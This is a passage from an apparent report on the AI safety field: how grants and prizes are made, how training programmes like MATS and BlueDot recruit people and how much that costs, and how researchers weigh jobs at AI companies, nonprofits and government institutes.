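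Slow grant decisions are a bigger drawback in a field that changes so quickly. Schmidt Sciences closed its call on trustworthy AI on 17 May 2026 and one on interpretability nine days later. It promised decisions on both by the end of the summer but had announced neither by 1 November. The head of the programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, which may have contributed to the delay.

With a prize, the funder doesn't have to predict who will succeed. SFF is offering between $5 million and $20 million to whoever starts a system of inspections in which frontier AI companies check each other's security before they deploy new models. Tallinn will give at least $5 million, and up to $5 million more if other donors contribute twice that extra amount. A prize works only if the funder can describe success precisely and the competitors can pay their own costs until they win. SFF has offered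 to consider grants towards the inspections to help with those costs.

The Corrigibility Research Fund gives prizes for finished research, and had paid out $75,000 by the end of September. Judges can read the work itself instead of guessing from a proposal how good it will be. But the money arrives too late to help someone who couldn't afford to do the work without it.

### Is there a shortage of grantmakers?

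In a job advertisement describing his team's methods, Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but that very few people could find and check projects for them. He expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and thought more than $100 million was plausible. If the organisation hired one person fewer, he wrote, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. It had often hired fewer people than it planned, and had just extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

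The blogger Scott Alexander doubted this. He named five organisations that he thought could usefully spend an extra $10 million: Palisade Research, Apollo Research, METR, the training programme MATS and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. He asked why they still lacked funds if money was plentiful and he could list them from memory. He also pointed to SFF, which takes on people for a month or two and lets them direct millions of dollars. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if the job is too hard for temporary staff, SFF should stop. Alexander had himself served as a recommender in the round that SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes.

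Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money:

- It may want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and money from other funders is harder to find.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar.
- It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and staff can't reassess every grantee every few months.
- It may be waiting for an investigation that nobody has had time to start.

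He added that some of these organisations might already have won a large grant that Alexander hadn't heard about. Another reader noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the previous year. Muehlhauser said his organisation already funded many of SFF's grantees. He had specific information that made him doubt some of the others, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time would have chosen differently. He also expected the new staff to spend most of their time on strategy and finding founders, which SFF's recommenders don't do.

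His reply answers only part of Alexander's question. More grantmakers would shorten the queue and allow more frequent reviews, but they wouldn't help an organisation that wants a different funder or one that falls below the bar. For groups Coefficient Giving already knows well, letting staff increase a grant without a full investigation might help as much as hiring. In September it announced shorter investigations and fewer approval steps, which are a partial move in that direction.

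SFF's record is also inconclusive. In 2025 it recommended a total of about $2.75 million for Palisade, METR, MATS and Tarbell. Its temporary evaluators therefore found four of Alexander's five organisations, but recommended far less for them than he had in mind. It is also easier to judge whether an established group deserves another $500,000 than whether it should triple in size.

The staff shortage partly depends on whom Coefficient Giving is willing to hire. Alexander had understood from an earlier discussion that it wanted people with about six years' experience, and complained that such appeals for applicants led thousands of people to apply in vain. Muehlhauser replied that some of his best hires had come straight from university, but that he could hire only a limited number of them without more managers. Another reader objected that those hires had all attended Harvard or Oxford. In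 September Coefficient Giving still described staff time as the main limit on its work, but in mid-October its careers page listed no open jobs.

Parikh disagrees with both of them about what is scarce. He would rather see the field get better at noticing important ideas that others have overlooked, and doesn't think evaluation hours are the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. The Transformative AI Fund's founders think the field lacks organisations because people with good ideas can't risk months without a salary while they look for money. They propose making more first grants of around $25,000, which many large funders consider too small to be worth investigating.

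## How training programmes bring people into the field

Most researchers enter AI safety through a training programme. The usual route starts with an online course or a student group, continues with a part-time research project and a full-time fellowship under a mentor, and sometimes ends in a job. The later programmes cost far more per person and reject most applicants.

### From the first course to paid research

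BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge and now runs free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Its first AI safety course had about 400 participants in 2022. BlueDot reports on its *About us* page that it has trained more than 10,000 people since then. The courses are cheap to run. The 2022 alignment course, for example, cost £440 per student. BlueDot has raised $71 million, but that money also pays for in-person programmes and grants to people changing careers, so dividing it by the number of students would overstate the cost of teaching them.

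Students can also join an AI safety group at their university. Kairos, founded in mid-2024, funds these groups and pairs their organisers with more experienced ones. It also runs SPAR, where people work with a mentor on a part-time, remote research project. Kairos (2026) announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. The money will also pay for workshops, a programme to start new organisations, and a shared database of promising candidates. Kairos had three employees in January 2026 and wants 18 by the end of the year.

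ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches people with some programming experience to build and experiment on machine-learning models. It helps people move from reading about alignment to doing experiments. One former MATS fellow wished he had done his fellowship a year later, because by then he had learned more machine learning at ARENA.

MATS is the largest of the full-time fellowships. Fellows spend about 12 weeks in Berkeley or London on a research project, with at least an hour a week from their mentor and help from a research manager. Many then continue for another 6 to 12 months. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, about 80% of fellows who applied for this extension in recent cohorts got it. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. A language model screened out the weakest applications and scored the rest, mentors ranked the applicants who got through,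 and MATS made about 120 offers.

Ryan Kidd, one of the two executive directors of MATS, put the cost of each additional fellow in 2026 at $40,800. MATS offered summer fellows a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, which would leave $13,800 for housing, meals, travel and staff. The cost has probably risen since. For the winter of 2027, MATS (2026) is offering fellows $6,400 a month, plus up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. Over 12 weeks the two could total about $62,000, although many fellows won't use the full computing allowance.

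Stipends are partly a matter of fairness, since not everyone can work unpaid for three months, but they aren't always what persuades people to come. In a 2024 survey, 30% of former fellows said they would have taken part unpaid. MATS had already lowered its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after alumni said they would have accepted less. The 2027 stipend reverses most of that cut.

AI companies run fellowships too. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Training Programs*, a secondary source, reports that Anthropic paid its fellows a stipend of $2,100 a week and hired more than 40% of them. The hiring rate doesn't show how well the fellowship trains people, because Anthropic decides both whom to admit and whom to hire.

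| Programme | Recent intake | Share of applicants accepted | Payment to participants | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot courses | over 10,000 since 2022 | 76% in 2022 | none | £440 per student in 2022 |
| Kairos university groups | over 100 organisers a semester | – | – | part of $50 million |
| SPAR | over 500 expected in the latest round | at least 8% | – | part of $50 million |
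| MATS, summer 2026 | 120 | about 5.5% | $15,000, plus housing, meals and travel | $40,800 per additional fellow |
| Anthropic fellowship | – | – | $2,100 a week | – |

These programmes have grown quickly. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, though Kairos thinks many of the additional applications were weaker. Open Philanthropy gave MATS about $5.8 million in total for two cohorts, through *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) and *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024). Kairos will now have about $25 million a year.

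### What happens to the participants

BlueDot's study of its 2022 alignment course is unusually complete because staff looked up all 342 people admitted, including those who didn't answer a survey. When the course began, 18 of them were working on AI safety. By early 2024 the number was 123, or 36%. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field, and BlueDot believed the course had mainly helped them get there sooner. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot thought most of them would have done something else without the course.

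MATS (2024) surveyed people from its first four cohorts, and 72 of them, or 46%, replied. Of those who replied, 78% were doing alignment research. That 78% includes the 29% of respondents who were working independently, so more than a third of the apparent successes had no employer in the field. Only 1.4% of respondents were working on making AI more capable.

Counting the people who didn't reply could change the result a great deal. A 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 said they were doing alignment research. The true share would be 36% if none of the others were, and 90% if all of them were. It is probably closer to 90%, since people doing alignment research may also ignore a survey, but the survey data can't confirm this.

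MATS (2026) got 123 replies to a later survey, from the third quarter of 2025. Its analysts warned that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer. Their table puts between 83% and 100% of each cohort at AI safety organisations, while their summary gives 50% to 80% or more. The table also places at least half of every cohort at frontier AI companies, so the categories must overlap a lot. Alumni most often credited the programme with improving their skills (32 people), strengthening their CVs (30) and giving them professional contacts (24).

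In its advertisement for summer 2026, MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety. Kidd's version of the claim covers only people who took part before 2025, a condition the advertisement omits. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's hiring needs, mentions similar results from several other programmes but advises caution, especially about short or remote ones.

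Kairos found about 80 former participants with full-time jobs in AI safety, which it called a conservative estimate. It used an AI agent to search for them, and staff then checked each match. Kairos hasn't said how many participants it searched for, so the count doesn't give a percentage, but its SPAR programme alone now admits more than 500 people in a round.

### What self-selection does to the figures

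These studies report where people went after a programme, but none has a comparison group, so readers can easily mistake the whole figure for the programme's effect. People who apply to an AI safety fellowship already want to work in AI safety, and the fellowship picks those with the best prospects, so many would have found a job in the field anyway.

According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the 2,200 people who applied to its summer 2026 programme, about a quarter, had applied before. Someone who reapplies after a rejection is likely to look for other ways into the field as well.

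The programmes already have the data for a better test. BlueDot turned down 108 applicants in 2022 and could have looked up their later careers along with those of the people it admitted. MATS has ranked lists and a waiting list, so it could compare people who narrowly got an offer with people who narrowly missed one. Because the two groups would have been similar when they applied, a large difference in their later careers would be good evidence that the fellowship matters.

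Some people who miss out on MATS join another fellowship, so this comparison would measure MATS against the next best programme, which is what a donor to MATS needs to know. But a funder who pays for most of the programmes, as Coefficient Giving does, would want to know what happens to people who get no training at all.

Testimony from alumni gives a little evidence of a programme's effect. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says the organisation almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS, and he is in a good position to judge. MATS also reported that 78% of respondents to the 2024 survey thought a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. But "possibly" is a weak claim, and former fellows have reason to be generous to a programme that paid them. A few respondents reported negative effects. One said that MATS had slightly harmed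 his relationship with his PhD supervisor, and another that it had slowed his involvement in the field.

### The cost of an additional researcher

A donor wants to know what it costs to add one researcher who wouldn't otherwise have entered the field. If a programme costs C and trains N people, then

cost per additional researcher = C / (N × (p₁ − p₀))

where p₁ is the share of participants who work in AI safety afterwards and p₀ is the share who would have done so without the programme. Outcome studies estimate p₁. Nobody has measured p₀ well, and it can matter more than anything else in the formula.

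Suppose a donor pays for 100 more MATS fellows at $40,800 each, a total of $4.08 million, and 80 of them go on to work in AI safety.

| Share who would have entered anyway | Additional researchers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | $51,000 |
| 20% | 60 | $68,000 |
| 40% | 40 | $102,000 |
| 60% | 20 | $204,000 |
| 70% | 10 | $408,000 |
| 75% | 5 | $816,000 |

If 70% of participants would have entered the field without the programme, rather than 20%, each additional researcher costs six times as much, even though the programme, its budget and its published success rate are the same. Both assumptions are plausible for a programme that accepts one applicant in 18.

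BlueDot's figures show a similar spread. The 2022 course cost about £150,000, which is about £1,400 per newcomer if it deserves credit for all 105, or £7,500 if it deserves credit only for the 20 who had shown no interest beforehand. Even £7,500 is very cheap, but it excludes the fellowships or grants that many of those people probably needed later. The true cost of a new researcher includes every stage, along with the money spent on people who drop out.

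Several programmes can count the same person as a success. Someone who takes a BlueDot course, does a SPAR project and then joins MATS may appear in all three programmes' results. A donor who added up the results would overcount the new researchers. Kairos hopes its shared database will eventually help programmes track their effects, which might reduce this double counting.

The $40,800 also leaves out the time mentors could spend on their own research. At the minimum of an hour a week each, 120 fellows take up about 1,440 hours over 12 weeks from some of the field's most productive people. The 80% success rate comes from earlier cohorts, most of them smaller. Additional fellows are people MATS would have turned down with a smaller budget, so they may be less likely to succeed, though perhaps also less likely to have succeeded without the programme.

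Counting researchers treats a person who enters a year early the same as one who would never have come. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, made an early attempt to deal with this by counting quality-adjusted research years. Its model estimates how long participants will spend on research and gives more weight to able researchers and to relevant topics. It then subtracts what they would have done without the programme. In a simplified form, for each participant,

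research years gained = (T₁ × q₁) − (T₀ × q₀)

Here T is the expected number of years in research and q is the weight for quality, with the programme (1) and without it (0).

If the 20 people BlueDot persuaded each stay for ten years, the other 85 each start one year sooner, and all the work has a weight of 1, the course adds 285 research years at about £530 each. If the 85 gain no time, it adds 200 years at about £750 each. These estimates are much closer together than £1,400 and £7,500 because starting a year early counts for only a tenth as much as a new ten-year career. The weights are harder to defend, because someone has to decide how many junior researchers equal one experienced researcher and which topics are relevant. A programme that makes those judgements about its own participants has an obvious reason to be optimistic.

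Kairos's new budget is much larger than its record so far can justify. To match the $204,000 per added researcher in the MATS example, Kairos would have to add about 245 researchers with its $50 million. Its search found about 80 people from roughly its first two years who had entered the field, and some of them would have done so anyway. But Kairos spent less in those years, and much of the new money will support organisers and founders, whose work isn't captured by counting researchers.

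### Mentors and jobs

Training more people is only useful if someone can supervise and employ them. Late in 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees said that technical organisations were short of senior people to supervise others, and that each senior researcher could mentor only a few juniors before the quality fell. Organisations therefore hired people who could already work alone, and relied heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trusted. This helps to explain why a reference from a well-known mentor is one of the most useful things a fellow can get.

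MATS has grown by recruiting mentors faster than fellows. It had 31 fellows and 7 mentors in 2022, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*, and 120 fellows and 100 mentors in the summer of 2026. The ratio fell from more than four fellows per mentor to about one. This suggests many researchers will take on one person for a few months, which is a much smaller commitment than hiring them. A few mentors do far more than others, such as the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who has worked with about 60 fellows.

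Jobs may be scarcer than places on programmes. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026, while McAleese counted only about 1,100 people in the whole field a year earlier. If 80% of the new fellows stayed, they alone would more than double the field within a year. The comparison isn't exact, because McAleese's count is incomplete and some people do several fellowships, but it makes an overall success rate of 80% across programmes very hard to believe.

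Each organisation can hire only a limited number of graduates. FAR AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 in a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Eight organisations would each have to grow by that much to employ one MATS cohort, and MATS has moved to three cohorts a year by adding one in the autumn (MATS, 2026). If the number of jobs is fixed, an additional graduate who gets a job takes it from somebody else. The employer may end up with a better researcher, but the field doesn't gain a person, and the cost per additional researcher is then far higher than any figure in the table.

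The supervision problem also limits growth. BlueDot's *Startup studio* sets a goal of going from about 2,000 people working full-time on AI safety to 100,000 by 2030, a 50-fold increase. If each senior researcher can train three newcomers at a time, and a newcomer needs three years to become a supervisor, the number of supervisors can quadruple every three years. At that rate, a 50-fold increase would still take more than eight years. Reaching the goal by 2030 would require many people who are already experienced in other fields and need little supervision.

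AI tools could make supervision less of a problem by doing some of the work, but MATS's interviewees expected the tools to make junior researchers less employable. Senior engineers could recognise and correct an AI system's badly designed code, while juniors tended to accept it. The organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years.

Kairos now thinks its most promising participants, roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top third of group organisers, can start doing useful work in five to nine months. It used to think they needed one to three years. The change matters a lot to a donor who expects transformative AI soon. Kairos thinks these people move faster mainly because they feel the problem is urgent, and some have dropped out of university or left well-paid jobs. People outside this group who do the same may find that few employers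 have room for them.

### Too many researchers, too few of everyone else

Critics say the programmes train too many junior researchers and too few people for other jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says research managers are particularly hard to find, even though a good manager doesn't need to be an outstanding researcher. Operations staff are also scarce, and an organisation without a capable head of operations may be unable to hire more researchers. Vacancies for generalists, who run programmes and organisations, often attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the employer's requirements. Employers want people who are both experienced and committed to the field's aims, and mostly find candidates who are only one or the other.

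The review counts 15 to 20 policy fellowships, which probably train several hundred people a year. At least a few left places unfilled despite plenty of applications. Candidates often need to understand how a government works from the inside, and some jobs require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a move to Washington or Brussels. People interviewed by MATS said that many technically strong applicants didn't know which agencies existed or how officials made policy, and recommended placing fellows directly in government offices and think tanks.

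The programmes largely accept the criticism. In April 2026 Kairos argued that generalists had become scarcer than researchers, and it has since started a residency for generalists with Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. MATS has added a track for people who want to start organisations or build the field. MATS's *BlueDot Impact (Dewi Erwan)* describes one part of the track, in which fellows work with BlueDot's chief executive on a new company or a recruitment project. Kidd also wants a residency of one to two years for senior researchers, which would address the shortage of mentors more directly. The Kairos residency and the MATS track are too new to have results.

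MATS also has evidence that employers still want many of the people it trains. In interviews, it found strong demand for researchers who can run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda. Most of the technical organisations expected people who can invent new agendas to become more valuable within two years. But such people are difficult to train, and employers often could not tell from a three-month project who could work independently.

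BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that employers most wanted people who could lead work on their own and cared about AI risk. When 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of organisations which programmes they recommended, BlueDot's courses came first, followed by the Talos Fellowship and MATS (*Survey results*). For jobs outside technical research, several leaders thought that a talented person, or one with one to three years of relevant experience, might need only a BlueDot course or a fellowship to learn enough about AI. This is encouraging for donors, because a short course for an experienced manager costs much less than training a researcher from scratch.

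These surveys are small, and MATS and BlueDot both seek funding for programmes meant to address the shortages they report. Employers' forecasts may also be wrong. When a reader asked MATS how well its 2024 report on hiring needs had held up, staff said they hadn't formally checked but thought the broad categories of researcher were still useful. They suggested looking again in two years.

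## How researchers choose where to work

Researchers invest years of work in a job, much as donors invest money, but most people can hold only one job at a time, so they can't spread the risk. A job also brings skills and contacts that make later work more valuable. According to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), this "career capital" can matter more than the direct effect of the work for someone just starting out.

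The value of career capital depends on how long a person has to use it. If someone has ten working years and spends the first two in a job that teaches them a lot but does no direct good, they have to be 25% more productive in the other eight to make up for it. The required gain is larger if transformative AI could arrive before the ten years are up and make the work useless. It is 31% with Ord's one in five chance of arrival within five years, and 48% with a 13% chance every year.

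80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explains that the charity has removed senior and mid-career jobs unrelated to transformative AI but still lists junior ones because they build career capital. Someone who expects transformative AI within three or four years has much less reason to take those junior jobs.

### What different employers offer

AI companies seem to pay far more than anyone else. A reader of Carlsmith's post about joining Anthropic put the company's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year, much of it presumably in shares. The reader compared this with the $184,000 that Open Philanthropy's fifth-highest-paid employee earned in 2023, but withdrew the comparison because the tax filing used for that figure left out many Open Philanthropy staff.

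Published salaries elsewhere are lower, though few are for research jobs. Manifund lists $160,000 for fellows at Schmidt Sciences in 2027, and $250,000 to $350,000 for software engineers at Survival and Flourishing Corp. 80,000 Hours says government institutes have trouble recruiting because they can't match company pay, but gives no figures.

Well-paid researchers can also fund other people's work. An Anthropic employee who replied to Carlsmith said the company matches early employees' donations three to one, up to half of their shares, and later employees' donations one to one, up to a quarter of their shares. An early employee with $1 million in shares could therefore direct $2 million to charity, and a later one $500,000. But a donation can replace the donor's own research only if a charity finds someone suitable to hire, and Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than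 people to work on them.

The table gives a rough comparison, and individual jobs can differ a lot.

| Employer | Pay | Computing and models | Freedom to publish | Main influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Highest, often with shares | The most computing, and unreleased models | Company may have to approve work | The company's models and safety rules |
| Independent nonprofit | Depends on grants | What grants can buy, plus any access companies allow | Mostly its own decision | Public evidence and new methods |
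| Government institute | Below companies | Public budgets, and models that companies submit for testing | May have to keep security findings secret | Officials and testing standards |
| University | Usually below companies | Often limited by grants | Usually wide | Other researchers and students |
| New organisation | Founders set it with their funder | Depends on the first grant | Founders decide | Whatever gap it fills |

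Working at a company doesn't guarantee access to its computing power, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found. Funders now offer some researchers who work outside companies larger computing budgets than before.

People move between all these employers. Three people who had worked on Open Philanthropy's big-picture AI research left in 2025. By Carlsmith's account, Tom Davidson joined the research group Forethought, Lukas Finnveden went to Redwood, and Carlsmith himself chose Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* mentions two people who left OpenAI. Jade Leung, who led governance work there, is now chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project.

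### Joining an AI company

Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the constitution for its Claude models, a document describing how they should behave. He thought this might be the most useful work he could do. He also wanted to see from the inside how a company deals with problems he had studied from a distance.

He admitted that the job might not address the main danger, because writing better instructions won't help much if a catastrophe is most likely to come from AI that disobeys them. He gave this argument some weight, but thought the work was worth trying and that he could move to something else at Anthropic if it proved a poor fit.

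A broader objection is that Anthropic makes a catastrophe more likely by intensifying the race to build powerful AI. Carlsmith accepts that it contributes to the race, but thinks the good it does probably outweighs this. Anthropic can study alignment on the most advanced models, publish the results, show people how models misbehave and push for better practices across the industry. When he imagined the AI industry without Anthropic, he felt worse about the industry. That is weak evidence because, as he points out, Anthropic's staff would be doing something else then. He is also wary of counting on the company to do the right thing when the commercial cost is very high.

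Carlsmith doesn't think Anthropic's overall effect settles whether he should work there. An employee usually strengthens whatever the employer is already doing, so someone who thinks a company is harmful should start by assuming that working there does harm. But a job can be an exception, and he thinks several safety researchers at AI companies have such jobs.

Some people would rather safety researchers worked on slowing or stopping AI development, which may be easier from outside the companies. Carlsmith supports a global halt to building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. But he replies that researchers would still have to use the extra time to make systems safe, and that companies can help the case for a halt by sharing evidence of danger. He has less of an answer to the worry that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's best people, and accepts that he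 is adding to the problem.

Carlsmith's move could also make Anthropic look more trustworthy than he thinks it is. To prevent this, he wrote that the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, that no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence and that a wiser world wouldn't let any of them build it yet. People who hear that another prominent safety researcher has joined Anthropic but don't read his post may not realize how limited his endorsement is.

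Before accepting the job, Carlsmith agreed terms for his writing. Anthropic has to approve anything he writes specifically about his work there. He can publish other work without approval, including on AI, as long as he makes clear that he is speaking only for himself. He also keeps the communications staff informally updated. He still expects social pressure and confidential information to restrict him somewhat. He plans to protect his independence of mind by staying in contact with people who hold different views, but he hasn't promised that his colleagues will never persuade him.

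Readers objected most to Carlsmith accepting shares. They argued that someone who helps decide whether a model is safe shouldn't lose a fortune by concluding that it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that this was a conflict of interest, but decided to keep the shares for now, partly to donate and partly for his own security and family. He discussed paying safety staff the same total in cash instead. This would remove much of the conflict without making capability research better paid than safety research, though employees might still stay quiet to protect a large salary. One Anthropic employee said that colleagues and a secure, high-status job biased their own judgement much more than shares did, but didn't claim that this was true of everyone. Paying cash would solve only a small part of the problem for people like that employee.

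### Refusing or resigning

The EA Forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* advises against joining any AI company. It argues that no company has a workable way to align AI smarter than humans, and that building an aligned superintelligence would take far more resources than building one that merely functions. It says one more researcher probably wouldn't improve the odds much, even one who resisted the pressure to conform. A researcher who made an important discovery might also be under contract not to share it outside the company.

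Carlsmith agrees that no company has an adequate plan, so the dispute is mostly about what a safety researcher can achieve inside one. The argument that one person makes little difference is weak by itself, since it applies equally to researchers at nonprofits. The case for refusing to work there is stronger if the researcher's presence helps the company recruit staff or gain trust, or if the company keeps the most useful results secret.

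Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In a post quoted in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026), he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His job was to make models more capable, so his resignation is better evidence about capability jobs than about safety jobs.

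Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, replied that he and others there shared Coxon's worry. He put the chance of such a catastrophe at more than 10% within the next decade, according to The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026). Hubinger stayed and Coxon resigned, though both think the danger is serious. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that people had quit AI companies with similar warnings before, but that this time important staff members who were staying agreed in public.

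Resigning can be influential. The Times of Israel reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, an audience few safety papers will ever have. But a person can make this kind of protest only once, and afterwards has no say in what happens inside the company. Staff can also protest without leaving. In July 2026, according to The National, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the American government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development. Coxon himself suggested that other researchers use the moment to demand different conditions.

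### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours thinks some jobs at frontier AI companies may be among the most useful anywhere, particularly in safety research, information security and the design of rules for releasing models. It advises people to avoid most other jobs there, including capability research, sales, marketing, fundraising and general operations, unless they are confident that the company is a force for good.

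The boundary between safety and capability work is often unclear. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers help train it. The technique made models easier to control but also more useful, and it probably sped up the industry. The charity guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall, but acknowledges that experts disagree about which research does.

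80,000 Hours advises people who join a company to keep friends outside it, save enough money to be able to leave, and check whether their role has changed. It has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to apply for other roles. Leaving can be harder than new employees expect. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

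80,000 Hours last revised this guide substantially in August 2024, so its comparison of the companies is out of date. More recently, and more urgently, the charity has told the companies' employees that their unusual influence "may disappear soon" and offered to help them use it, either where they are or elsewhere.

Some critics think 80,000 Hours has sent people to these companies too readily. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* objects that the charity's job board listed positions at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety without warning applicants about the companies' behaviour, and that some of these jobs were closer to lobbying or engineering support. The charity's guide now includes many warnings, though people who go straight to the job board may not read it. 80,000 Hours also discloses that its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden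 Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

### Who would do the job otherwise

The good a person does by taking a job depends partly on who would have taken it instead. Suppose an AI company and a government institute each have one safety job, and Maya and Leo are the only suitable candidates. The table shows how much useful work each would do in a year, in arbitrary units.

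| | Company | Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | 10 | 8 |
| Leo | 9 | 3 |

Maya would do her best work at the company, but she and Leo produce more in total if she takes the institute job and he takes the company job. They produce 17 units that way and 13 the other way around. Maya is better than Leo at both jobs, but by only 1 unit at the company and by 5 at the institute, so her comparative advantage is at the institute.

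The answer changes if the company has room for both of them. Together they would produce 19 units there, even with nobody at the institute, compared with 17 if Maya went to the institute. When a new employee doesn't take anyone else's place, there is no replacement's output to subtract from their own. Experienced researchers who can supervise others are closer to this situation, since employers struggle to find enough of them. Recent graduates of training programmes compete for fewer jobs and are easier to replace.

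80,000 Hours is unconvinced by the replaceability defense of harmful work, which holds that someone else would do the job anyway. Employers usually offer a job to the person they expect to do it best, so that person will probably do more harm than the next candidate would. Suppose Maya would do 6 units of harm in a job advancing AI capabilities, and Leo, the next candidate, would do 5. If Maya takes the job instead of Leo, she adds 1 unit of harm. If the company hires them both, she adds all 6. The charity thinks high salaries and fast hiring are signs that AI companies are short of good staff, which makes them more likely to hire both.

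One anonymous adviser to 80,000 Hours argued that one more person would add only 1/6,000 to capability research, because about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021. That person, the adviser said, might learn enough to become a leader in safety. But the teams that train the most capable models are much smaller, and one person can make a larger difference there. 80,000 Hours warns that people can use such reasoning to excuse unethical work, and suggests looking for a less harmful way to get the same experience.

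### How money and status affect research topics

Researchers also have to choose a topic, and it is easier to choose one that has funding. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) found $28 million of technical safety grants for that year in Open Philanthropy's database, and classified 68% of the money as going to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave. Most of the money came from a single call for benchmark proposals. Grants for everything else fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to a projected $10.8 million in 2024.

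The 68% is a share of an incomplete total. The analysis took a few hours in October 2024, and its author classified most of the grants by name alone. Coefficient Giving now says it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024, six times the $28 million the analysis found. The categories differ somewhat, but the database had probably also missed many grants. The roughly $19 million that the analysis counted for evaluations is only 11% of the larger total, though that total may include other evaluation grants. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* gives the 68% as a share of about $50 million, which doesn't match the original analysis.

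Open Philanthropy's benchmark call shows how one funder can affect what researchers work on. It included a grant of $1,052,500 to the Algorithmic Research Group for tests of language models, enough to support a small team. defun (2024), in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, objected that at least two of the grants went to professors who were also developing AI agents. People who build agents may be the best at testing them, but developers can also use a good benchmark to see what to improve.

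*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* raises the concern that evaluations would reveal when AI became dangerous without stopping anyone from building it. It argues that very few grants aimed directly at making systems aligned, controllable or safely built. Coefficient Giving's priorities seem to have changed since then. Longterm Wiki reports that the funder opened a $40 million call in 2025 covering 21 areas of technical research. The 2026 grants to Resolution and Redwood alone total about 12 times the evaluation funding in the 2024 analysis.

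Other topics remain hard to fund because they don't belong to an established research area. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* says nobody is responsible for some basic problems in AI safety, whereas aviation has authorities that certify aircraft and investigators who study accidents. Work on such topics may bring a researcher fewer publications than a new benchmark would, and less prestige than a job at a famous company. Independent-minded students also have one fewer source of money, because the Future of Life Institute has paused its PhD fellowship, according to Manifund.

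### Starting a new organisation

Coefficient Giving thinks many people, especially employees of frontier AI companies, could do more good by starting their own projects. Through Project Tailwind, which it launched in September 2026, it invites them to apply for money to do so. It also pays a reward to people who refer successful founders. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three levels of funding:

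| Stage | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000–$2 million | 9–18 months | Test an idea and build a team |
| Seed | $2 million–$20 million | 18–36 months | Launch and expand an organisation |
| Scale | $20 million–$200 million or more | not stated | Back an outstanding team or expand a proven organisation |

Founders can get pre-seed money before setting up a legal entity, and can apply for the next stage after three months if the work is going well. Coefficient Giving encourages them to pay themselves and their staff competitive salaries. But at a salary of $550,000 a year, $200,000 would pay one person for less than five months, and $2 million would pay two people for 18 months with about $350,000 left for everything else. Most founders who leave a frontier company will probably have to take a pay cut, and may also give up unvested shares.

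Halcyon Futures also helps people start organisations. According to Manifund, it offers up to $500,000 to people changing careers, up to $3 million to new nonprofits and $5 million or sometimes much more to companies. Halcyon says it has supported 200 career changes and helped launch 30 organisations, which have raised $500 million in further funding. That is an average of about $17 million per organisation, but a few companies could account for most of it. Halcyon doesn't report how many of the 30 failed. BlueDot runs a five-day programme in San Francisco where founders can win up to $200,000.

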